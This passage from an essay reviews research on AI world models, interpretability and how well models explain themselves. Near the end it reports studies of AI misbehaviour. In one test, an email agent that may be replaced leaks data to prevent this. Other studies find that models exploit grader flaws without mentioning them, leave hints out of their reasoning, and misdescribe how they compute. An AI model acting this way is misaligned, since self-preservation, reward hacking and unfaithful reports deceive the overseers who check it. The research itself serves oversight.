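The researchers warn that their theorem does not show whether an agent uses the model to plan or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Their "world model" is a set of probabilities that an observer can work out from the agent's choices. Other researchers use the term for video generators or learned simulators, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning surprisingly ambiguous.

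Later work has relaxed several of the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes choose at random and can see only part of their world. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that agents do well on average. Nayebi also stresses that no such theorem can show that an agent must represent distinctions its tasks never test, the same limit the handshake table illustrates.

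Nayebi proves another limit that matters more for explanation. Even a perfect model of what each action would lead to does not, in general, determine what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. Suppose half of all patients recover if they take a drug, and half recover if they do not. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill without it and prevent everyone else from recovering. The probabilities are the same either way, but only if the drug has the second effect did the patients who took it and recovered do so because of it. A system could therefore have an accurate model of what each action would lead to and still be unable to explain why a particular patient got better.

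### Brains that minimise prediction error

The contrast between people and machines is also open to question because human brains, too, may minimise prediction error. This is the central claim of predictive processing, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark helped develop. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise it, or the person can act to make it come true, for instance by moving a hand to where the brain predicts it will be.

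Suppose someone expects a lamp post to be 20 metres away, but their eyes suggest 26. In a simple version of the theory, the brain settles on the distance d that minimises

(d − 20)²/v₁ + (26 − d)²/v₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the expectation and of the visual evidence, so that a less reliable source has less influence. If the two are equally reliable, the result is 23 metres. If fog makes v₂ three times as large as v₁, it is 21.5 metres. This quantity is very like the losses that engineers use to train machines, and it has no term for reasons either.

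If the theory is right, human brains minimise prediction error and people still learn to explain things, so minimising prediction error cannot by itself prevent a system from understanding. Supporters of the theory would add that brains predict well because they model the causes of what people see and hear.

But the theory is controversial. Critics say it is flexible enough to fit almost any finding. They also ask why people do not stay in a dark, quiet room, where little would surprise them. Supporters answer that people's brains predict food, warmth and company, so such a room would soon produce large prediction errors. A defender of the argument from aims can also reply that premise 1 was about what people want, not what their neurons minimise. This is fair, but it means the argument compares a person's aims with a machine's loss. Even if brains do minimise prediction error, a machine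 that does the same might still understand nothing, because it may learn from much poorer data and be unable to act on the world.

### Machine learning that aims at explanation

Some researchers have built explanation into machine learning. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, describe the explanation-based learning of the 1980s. The program starts with general knowledge about a subject and uses it to prove that each training example belongs to a category. For instance, it might have rules that a cup is an open container that is stable and easy to lift, that things with flat bottoms are stable, and that light things with handles are easy to lift. Given one red mug, it can prove that the mug is a cup. The proof doesn't use the mug's colour, so the program learns that any light, open container with a flat bottom and a handle is a cup.

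A program like this can learn from a single example because it already has a theory, and its explanations can be no better than that theory. Besold and Uckelman add that its proofs may be far from what a person would recognise as an explanation.

They also describe three standards for machine learning that the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed in 1988.

- Weak: the system's predictions improve as it gets more data.
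- Strong: the system also states what it has learned in symbols, such as rules.
- Ultra-strong: the system also teaches users what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would by studying the data alone.

The ultra-strong standard makes explanation a measurable goal. Researchers could give one group the training data and another group the system's account of what it learned, then test both groups on new cases. Besold and Uckelman note that most modern systems meet the weak standard. By Michie's standards, premise 3 describes only the least ambitious kind of machine learning.

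Thórisson goes further and argues that a machine able to learn about anything without a teacher would have to produce explanations.

1. Such a learner will keep meeting unfamiliar things, and can observe only a small part of the world.
2. It must therefore form hypotheses, many of which will be wrong or conflict with one another.
3. To decide which hypotheses to keep, it must weigh arguments for and against them based on its experience.
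4. A coherent set of such arguments is an explanation.

These explanations are for the learner's own use, not for other people. Thórisson infers that a general learner also needs knowledge of causes and some ability to inspect its own knowledge, and doubts that purely statistical methods can provide this.

Step 3 is the most doubtful. When a neural network makes a mistake, the training program adjusts its parameters to reduce the error, but this procedure does not construct an argument for one hypothesis over another. Thórisson allows the arguments to be implicit, which avoids this objection but makes the claim much harder to test. If any successful revision of a hypothesis counts as an implicit argument, ordinary training might already involve explanation in Thórisson's sense, without giving anyone an answer to a why-question.

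## Experiments on what trained models contain

Step 4 of the argument from aims is that machine learning yields models that come without explanations. Researchers can test this by examining what a model contains after training. The theorems about causal models cannot settle the question, because few networks meet their conditions. Most of the experiments use small worlds, such as a board game, where researchers know exactly what a model would have to represent.

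### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Someone with a list of the squares played so far can work out the position, but only by following all the captures.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of squares, such as E3 or D6, without the rules or the layout of the board. On games outside the training data, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It could not have achieved this by memorising games, because a copy trained without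 any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

The researchers used probes to test whether the model represented the board. Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict a fact from the activations, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. The best probes got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe using activations from an untrained network.

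A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the board, but the model might not use it. The researchers therefore altered the activations. They left the list of moves alone and changed the activations in small steps until the probe reported that one disc, on E6 for instance, was black instead of white:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

This is the rule for training a network, applied to the activations x instead of the parameters. L measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board, and α is the step size. The model's predictions changed to match the moves that were legal on the altered board, so the representation helps to produce the predictions.

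Li and colleagues looked for black and white discs, and their simplest probes, which only add up weighted activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong. As Yuan and Søgaard (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Neel Nanda and colleagues reduced this to less than 10% by asking whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. This showed that the model did represent the board in a simple form.

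Yuan and Søgaard also wanted evidence that did not depend on probes, which can pick up accidental correlations. They trained seven language models on Othello and tried to map the activations of one model onto those of another, without telling the program which positions corresponded. The match was up to 99% accurate. This suggests that different models learn much the same structure, though agreement between models doesn't by itself show that the structure is the board. After training on the full set of random games, the models had error rates below 0.1% when they had to produce one move and between 2.8% and 6.2% when they had to produce two in a row.

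According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier research found that Othello-GPT first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Other researchers have described its workings as a "bag of heuristics". These descriptions are compatible, since a network could update its representation of the board using many narrow rules that each deal with a few squares.

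### From memorising sums to computing them

In modular addition, counting starts again from 0 on reaching a fixed number, the modulus, as on a clock. If the modulus is 7, the only numbers are 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7. A network could learn this by memorising a table of the 49 sums, but the table would have no entry for 5 + 4 if the training data left it out.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes how researchers trained a small network on sums of this kind and found that it had apparently just memorised them. One researcher left the training running during a vacation. When the researcher returned, the network was also correctly solving most sums outside its training data, and it had become simpler internally. Researchers call this sudden improvement "grokking". In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network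 was doing.

The network represents each number as an angle on a circle. With a modulus of 7, each step is 360° ÷ 7, or about 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Together they make 462.9°, which is 102.9° after a full turn, and that is the angle for 2. The circle takes care of starting again. A network can add angles by combining their cosines and sines:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

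It then has to turn the angle back into a number. One way is to score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. On this circle 2 scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 0.62, and with a larger modulus the scores would be closer still. The network therefore uses several circles on which the numbers go round at different speeds, and adds up the scores. With three circles, the scores for 5 + 4 are:

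| Possible answer | Normal speed | Double speed | Triple speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Each wrong answer comes close on one of the circles, but only the right answer scores well on all three. The method gives the correct answer for any pair of numbers, including pairs the network never trained on. This is a clear case of training for prediction producing a general method that the training did not require.

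Whether a network finds a rule or memorises depends partly on the data. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes a 2017 experiment in which large networks learned completely random labels without error. The same networks generalised well when trained on real labels.

The network that learned modular addition did nothing else, but similar methods occur in general-purpose models. Queloz and Beckmann report a 2026 finding about Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. When asked for the month eight months after June, the model converts the problem to 8 + 6, adds the numbers using just 28 neurons, gets 14, and converts this back to February. It uses the same neurons for ordinary sums, weekdays and hours. The model uses circles suited to decimal arithmetic, rather than the 12-position circle the researchers had expected for months.

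### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a law of gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

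Vafa and colleagues gave the model a little training on a new task and observed how it generalised. They did not rely on probes, because a probe may find many kinds of information in a network without showing which kind the network uses. Any learner has to go beyond a small set of examples, and its inductive bias is the way it tends to do so. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should tend to generalise in terms of masses, distances and speeds.

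The test is easiest to follow for Othello. The researchers gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained a model on 100 labelled games, and had it label other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. Because the labels were random, a new position had no right answer, so the researchers could not score accuracy. They checked instead whether the model

- gave the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same position
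- tended to give different labels to different positions.

A model that labels everything 0 passes the first check and fails the second. After learning to predict Othello moves, a network of the type used in language models scored 0.70 on the first check and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The same network without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not led the network to generalise based on the board.

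The orbit model did badly on a similar test. It treated very different physical situations alike and very similar ones differently. The researchers also trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and then had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance makes no difference to the force. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and speeds, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

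Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and asked for the forces at the rest. Most of the results were poor. The prompt described the orbit but did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to recognise a law they could have stated if asked.

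The Othello results suggest why a model can predict well without recovering everything behind the data. Models often confused positions that had the same legal moves. Predicting the next move never requires telling such positions apart, so training did not force the models to do so.

When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to identify which colour had more discs on the board, the network that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not. What it had learned about the board was therefore useful for this new task, even though it did not rely on the board when generalising from a hundred arbitrary labels. Li and colleagues' result and Vafa and colleagues' result can both be right, because a network may represent something and use it for some tasks but not others.

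Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit model had failed. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval an unrelated random starting representation, so the representations of neighbouring positions began as different from one another as those of distant positions. Training only partly corrected this. The best linear estimate of position from the representations had an R² of 0.86, which is too imprecise for a law that depends on distance.

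Liu and colleagues trained new models on coordinates given as ordinary numbers, adding noise so that the models learned to tolerate small errors. They then varied how many past positions each model could use, and probed it for the force on the planet and the measurements of its elliptical orbit.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
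| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Physics explains the result for two positions. If Δt is the short time between observations, then approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. To do better, a model has to work out the acceleration, which depends on gravity. A model given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the orbit along it.

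The model with 100 positions also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone who cared only about accuracy would have chosen this Keplerian model. This is better evidence for step 4 than the original failure, because the model predicted well without centring on the force that explains the orbits. But the cause was a design choice, and the researchers limited the other model to two positions because they already knew what Newton's laws require. They also used probes, so they did not show that their Newtonian model would pass Vafa and colleagues' test. As they point out, the network does not output Newton's equations, and a probe can find the force only if someone thinks to look for it.

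### Training on explanations

The loss used to train all these models had no term for reasons. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues added one in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021). They trained agents, programs that learn by acting and receiving rewards, to pick the odd one out of four objects in a simulated room. The odd one out was the only object that was unique in some feature, such as colour or texture. Some agents also had to predict short explanations, generated by a program during training, that described an object's relevant features or stated what made a choice right or wrong.

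Agents that learned to predict explanations solved the task more than 90% of the time. In a three-dimensional room, agents that didn't learn to predict them did little better than chance. Predicting explanations also helped more than learning to reconstruct the whole image, although the image contains more information. Giving agents the explanations as input didn't help, and neither did irrelevant explanations.

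In a second experiment, the correct object during training was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could succeed by attending to any one of them. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature. Agents whose explanations had mentioned only shape chose by shape more than 85% of the time, and the same happened with texture. The rewards had been identical, so the explanations alone caused the difference.

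The third experiment required agents to find a cause for themselves. In each round, only one kind of feature earned rewards, and the agent could not observe which. In the first three trials, it could change the colour, shape or texture of one object and see whether picking the resulting odd one out earned a reward. The fourth trial was a test with ten times the reward. Agents trained with explanations learned to experiment and then choose correctly, while those trained without them never learned the task.

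The results resemble Williams and Lombrozo's experiment with glorps and drents, in which people who explained were more likely to find a better rule than the easy one. But those people came up with their own explanations and weren't told whether they were right, while the agents needed many repetitions and learned from explanations generated by a program that already had the answer. Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that explanations are necessary, since enough data might have taught the agents the same things.

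*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found that systems trained only on recorded data can learn strategies for discovering causes and use them once they can act, particularly if the training includes explanations. This counts against the view that a system trained on past data can never learn to experiment.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to the behaviour of language models. It trained two copies of a model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents appealed to affordability and the second's to American values. Both copies then trained on identical conversations expressing the preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the second favoured more pro-American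 positions on politics.

The researchers used the same method to discourage harmful behaviour. In their test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this, for instance by leaking data. One model initially did something harmful in 68% of cases, but only 5% after training on documents that explained the intended principles and then on examples of good behaviour. A comparison model trained only on the examples, with reasoning included, still did so in 48%. Adding detail to a bare list of rules improved behaviour as well as adding explanations did. Explanations were better at stopping the model from reinterpreting its rules to justify harm, which fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with detailed rules.

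Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a similar difference in Anthropic's model. Training it on examples of good behaviour in tempting situations reduced its rate of harmful choices from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The new responses may have been better in other ways, so the added reasoning may not explain all of the further drop.

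Such effects do not always last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems had little effect on its behavior in realistic tests, and that the effects in other tests tended to disappear after later reasoning training. The other two teams used different documents, and Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of theirs survived further training. It is still uncertain how far explanations change a model's behavior in unfamiliar situations.

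### Whether these structures amount to understanding

Philosophers have begun to build accounts of understanding on results like these. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish three levels of understanding.

- Conceptual understanding: the model has a single representation that connects the many ways in which something can appear.
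- State-of-the-world understanding: the model connects such representations to form facts, and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding: the model has a compact procedure that replaces many memorised facts.

Their example of the first level is a pattern of activations in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in descriptions, pictures and different languages. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a representation must also help to cause the model's behaviour. This is their reply to the objection that any good predictor will contain something that correlates with the bridge, and that a correlate need not represent it. When researchers amplified this pattern and asked about the model's physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." Othello-GPT's board fits the second level, and the method for modular addition fits the third, which is the closest to explanatory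 understanding.

Freeborn proposes a single standard for understanding, which systems can meet to different degrees. A system understands some property of a thing if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, connects reliably to the thing and supports good predictions. To count as real, a regularity must allow a description of the data that is shorter than a list of them, and predict better than chance. By this standard, a table like LOOK-UP fails because it only lists the data, while EQUATION has some understanding of falling objects.

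Freeborn argues that neural networks often do understand by this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured". Their internal variables may not match the natural ones, and the networks do not derive results explicitly from more basic principles and tend to rely on many fragments that each work locally. As an illustration, Freeborn trained a network with 697 parameters on points from a smoothly curved landscape. It produced a close copy made of flat pieces, which is useful for finding the height at a given spot but contains no simple equation for the landscape. The orbit model, which behaved as if gravity followed a different law in each sample, seems an extreme case of fractured understanding. Freeborn does not claim that meeting the standard is enough for scientific understanding, especially the kind that involves causal explanation.

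Queloz and Beckmann object to the word "fractured" because it implies that something whole has broken. They instead call language models polyphonic, meaning that many mechanisms of uneven quality work in parallel and jointly produce each output. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day. Each new group reads the earlier jurors' notes and adds its own, and the jury reaches one verdict although no juror sees the whole case.

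Claude uses two mechanisms to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the answer is near 92, and the other uses the last digits to work out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. Mechanisms can also stand in for one another. When researchers disabled a part of GPT-2 that helped it supply a name in a sentence, other parts took over. In another study, twenty searches for the part of GPT-2 responsible for a task found several different parts, each of which could do the task with little help from the others.

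For this reason, Queloz and Beckmann warn against judging models as we judge people. If a person can explain something, we reasonably expect that they can also predict and control it, and if they can't explain it, we doubt that they understand it. But a language model may give a good answer by using crude shortcuts, or a bad one because other mechanisms overrode a sound method. They propose that a model understands a subject if mechanisms that reflect the subject's structure operate reliably when needed and determine the model's output. This weakens premise 2 and its converse for machines, because explaining and the other abilities that go with understanding may depend on different mechanisms.

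One objection to all three accounts is that researchers chose what to look for in these networks and interpreted what they found. An orrery also has a structure that matches the solar system, and moving one of its planets changes what it shows, but the person turning the handle is the one who comes to understand the planets' motion. Perhaps, similarly, the researchers understand and the networks do not.

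The experiments answer part of this objection. When Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match, so the network was using that structure whether or not anyone interpreted it. Networks also learn their structure from data and can apply it to new cases, while a craftsman has to design an orrery's gears. These differences matter on an ability-based account of understanding, or on one that requires the right history. They will not persuade someone who thinks understanding requires grasping in Strevens's sense, which probes do not test for.

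But explaining a model's output may not depend on settling this. Queloz and Beckmann describe a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was told about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and had to suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. Anthropic's researchers found that the patient's details had activated a representation of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which had in turn activated representations of its other symptoms. When they suppressed the representation of preeclampsia, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would point to a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. This explains why the model suggested visual disturbances, and the explanation would be equally correct if the model understood nothing about medicine. But to find it, the researchers had to train a second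 network to approximate the model's computation in simpler terms.

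## Tests of the explanations that AI systems give

Researchers had to examine Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal workings to find out why it suggested asking about visual disturbances. Asking the model would have been much easier, but language models explain both the world and themselves fluently, and fluency is weak evidence that an explanation is good. A pupil can recite a proof without understanding it, and people confidently give reasons that had no effect on their choices.

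A model's explanation of a subject and its explanation of its own output need different tests, and a model could pass either test and fail the other. If a model explains why bridges fall, a tester can check the answer against the facts and check whether the model can apply what it said. To test a model's explanation of why it gave a particular answer, the tester has to find out what produced that answer.

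### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can use the concepts they define. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements. The researchers argue that short exams work for people because people tend to misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so a few questions are enough to expose it.

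The researchers call a small set of questions a keystone if any person who answers all of them correctly must have the concept right. More formally, an interpretation f of a concept gives each possible use of it the value 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid), and f* is the correct interpretation. A set S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might hold,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*.

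This may fail for a language model, because the model might have an interpretation that no person would have. It could then answer every question in S correctly and still get other questions wrong.

The researchers used definitions as their keystones. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. Of these definitions, 94.2% were correct. The models then had to classify examples by whether they fitted each concept, write new examples under certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The table shows how often the models failed these tasks for concepts they had defined correctly.

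| Task | All models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Writing examples | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Editing examples | 40% | 29% | 52% |

Guessing would give an error rate of 50% on the first task. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

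*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a correct definition does not guarantee understanding in people either, because students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. It also notes that the study had no human comparison group and took its examples of psychological biases from 40 posts on a Reddit forum. The post objects that the researchers doubled their error rates so that 1 would mean guessing, and it halves all the published figures to correct for this. But the researchers had doubled only the classification figures, so the post understates the errors on the other two tasks. Even with its lower figures, the post treats the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

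Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that one definition is too easy a test. In a simulation, they also required a model to classify several examples correctly before crediting it with the concept. This only modestly changed how well it did on further examples. They also list mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but selected mistakes cannot show how often people would fail the same tasks.

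The study includes no human results, so it is weak evidence that the models fail in ways people never do. It is better evidence that these models' correct definitions of a concept were a poor guide to how well they could use it. This is only limited evidence against inferring understanding from explanation, because a model could repeat a definition from a textbook, and a definition does not answer a why-question.

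The researchers also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to say whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before answering. A consistent but mistaken idea of the concept cannot alone explain these contradictions. DeepSeek-R1 was still one of the two worst models at editing examples.

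### Whether newer models still show the gap

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports a wider set of self-consistency tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Scores ran from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The models averaged 0.89 when judging their own examples of a concept, but only 0.67 when judging their own non-examples. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.69. In another test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, and then answer the rewritten question. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, little better than chance.

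*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) studied a related problem by comparing how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable answers. In one set of tasks with reasoning switched off, two newer models, GPT-5.1 and a Claude Opus model, scored 0.93 to 0.96 at judging, but GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing and Opus 0.08 lower. Turning reasoning on closed the gap when the models could work through a rule step by step.

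These tests suggest that stating a rule and using it were still partly separate abilities in the models of late 2025. The tests use different concepts and tasks from the 2025 study, so they do not show how far the error rates found in that study have fallen.

Consistency also does not guarantee that a model is right. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. After adjusting for scores on a medical exam, they found that the more consistent models made more of these mistakes. They estimate that the odds of a mistake are about three times as high at perfect consistency as at chance-level consistency. This result comes from comparing only ten models, and within a single model, consistency did not predict which concepts led to mistakes. Some models may also tend to approve whatever they are shown, which would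 make them look consistent and let errors through.

### Explaining why an action should work

Definitions are a narrow kind of explanation. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested explanations of causes. A language model repeatedly chose an action, explained why that action should help, and then received measurements of the results. Chacón Sartori counted an action as successful if the result improved, and an explanation as successful if the measurements changed as it implied.

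In one task, the model tried to make a program run faster by choosing instructions for the compiler, the software that translates the program for the processor. It was given only indirect measurements, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory. In the other task, it adjusted the settings for training a neural network and was given measurements that showed directly whether training was going well.

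| Task | Actions that succeeded | Explanations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program | 72% | 41% |
| Training a network | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler test, the model proposed a change to reduce failed memory look-ups. The program became up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of failed look-ups stayed at about 22.2%, so something else had caused the improvement. In one network test, the model correctly identified what had made training unstable, but its remedy increased the error on new data from 0.77 to 1.17. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not have used coherence to judge whether they were true or whether the proposed changes would work.

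Chacón Sartori concludes that the model's actions are not based on its explanations. The compiler results support this to some extent, because good actions often came with bad explanations. The network results are weaker support, because an action based on a correct explanation can still fail, just as a treatment can fail after a correct diagnosis. A test of whether the actions depended on the explanations would have to change an explanation and check whether the action changed too. The two tasks also differ in many ways besides how much the model could observe, and a measurement can move in the predicted direction by coincidence. The study does show that a model can succeed at a task without explaining it correctly, or the reverse.

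### How Claude says it adds

In all these tests, the researchers could check the model's statements against facts outside it. Checking what a model says about its own processing is harder, but Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a case where researchers could compare Claude's explanation with its actual processing. As Queloz and Beckmann described, Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit. But when asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in schools: 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.

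Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training. Its explanation therefore need not match its method. The question "How did you work that out?" is also slightly ambiguous, since it can be a request for a method that the listener could use. The school method answers that request and shows why the sum is 95, but it is a false account of how Claude got there.

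Claude's explanations of how it reached an answer are sometimes accurate. When it wrote out the steps for finding the square root of 0.64, researchers found an internal representation of the step it described, taking the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. When they suggested an answer to such a problem, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

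These comparisons are slow. A person needed several hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. Anthropic also says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it finds may come from the tools themselves. Finding no sign of a calculation is therefore weaker evidence than finding the two parallel routes for addition.

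### Hints that models do not mention

Researchers can test many more explanations if they themselves introduce something that influences a model's answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that irrelevant features could change models' answers, such as the correct answer always being "(A)" in the examples they were given, and that the models' written reasoning hardly ever mentioned these features. Those models had not been trained to reason at length.

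In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, or a note giving an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access to a system. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged using it.

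Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Training Claude further on difficult problems, with rewards for correct answers, made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

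The researchers also trained models in settings where they could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw, such as a hint that pointed to a wrong answer that the grader would accept. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Later work found that the result depends on how hard the hint is to use. A model can copy an answer from a hint without mentioning it. The evaluation organisation METR tested hints that models could use only by working through several steps, and found that their written reasoning nearly always revealed the hint. Researchers at Google DeepMind likewise found that models struggle to hide their reasoning when they need to write it down to solve a problem. Written reasoning is therefore more reliable evidence of long calculations than of small influences, such as a suggestion from the user.

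Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Sometimes a model consistently answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, which suggests that it answered from a preference for saying yes. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. The lower rate is reassuring, but the method detects only influences that make a model contradict itself.

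### Evidence of self-knowledge

A model that fails to report some influences on its answers may still be able to report others. A correct report may only be a good guess, as Nisbett and Wilson argued about people, so a better test is whether the model can report something that an outsider with the same text could not have worked out.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested whether a model could notice changes to its own activations. He first recorded the pattern of activations that corresponded to a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred this from its own words.

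With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Its detection was unreliable, but the lack of false alarms makes it hard to dismiss the successes as guesses.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the studies of choice blindness. He inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Normally, the model answered that the word was an accident. If he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the reply, it was more likely to answer that it had meant the word and to give a reason. The model seems to check its earlier activations when judging whether it meant a word, but the reason it gives is still invented.

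Other researchers soon obtained the same 20% success rate from a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. But the model did badly when they rephrased the task, for instance by asking it to pick the injected concept from a list. It judged the strength of an injected pattern correctly up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Detecting that something has changed may therefore be easier for a model than identifying what changed.

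Training can make models' self-reports more accurate. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between things such as flats or loans according to randomly chosen weights for each feature. The models saw examples of choices but not the weights. Their answers about how heavily they weighed each feature correlated with the true weights at around 0.5. Training the models on correct answers for some kinds of choice raised the correlation for other kinds to around 0.75. This method is like comparing stockbrokers' stated weights with the weights that fit their decisions, except that the researchers set the true weights themselves.

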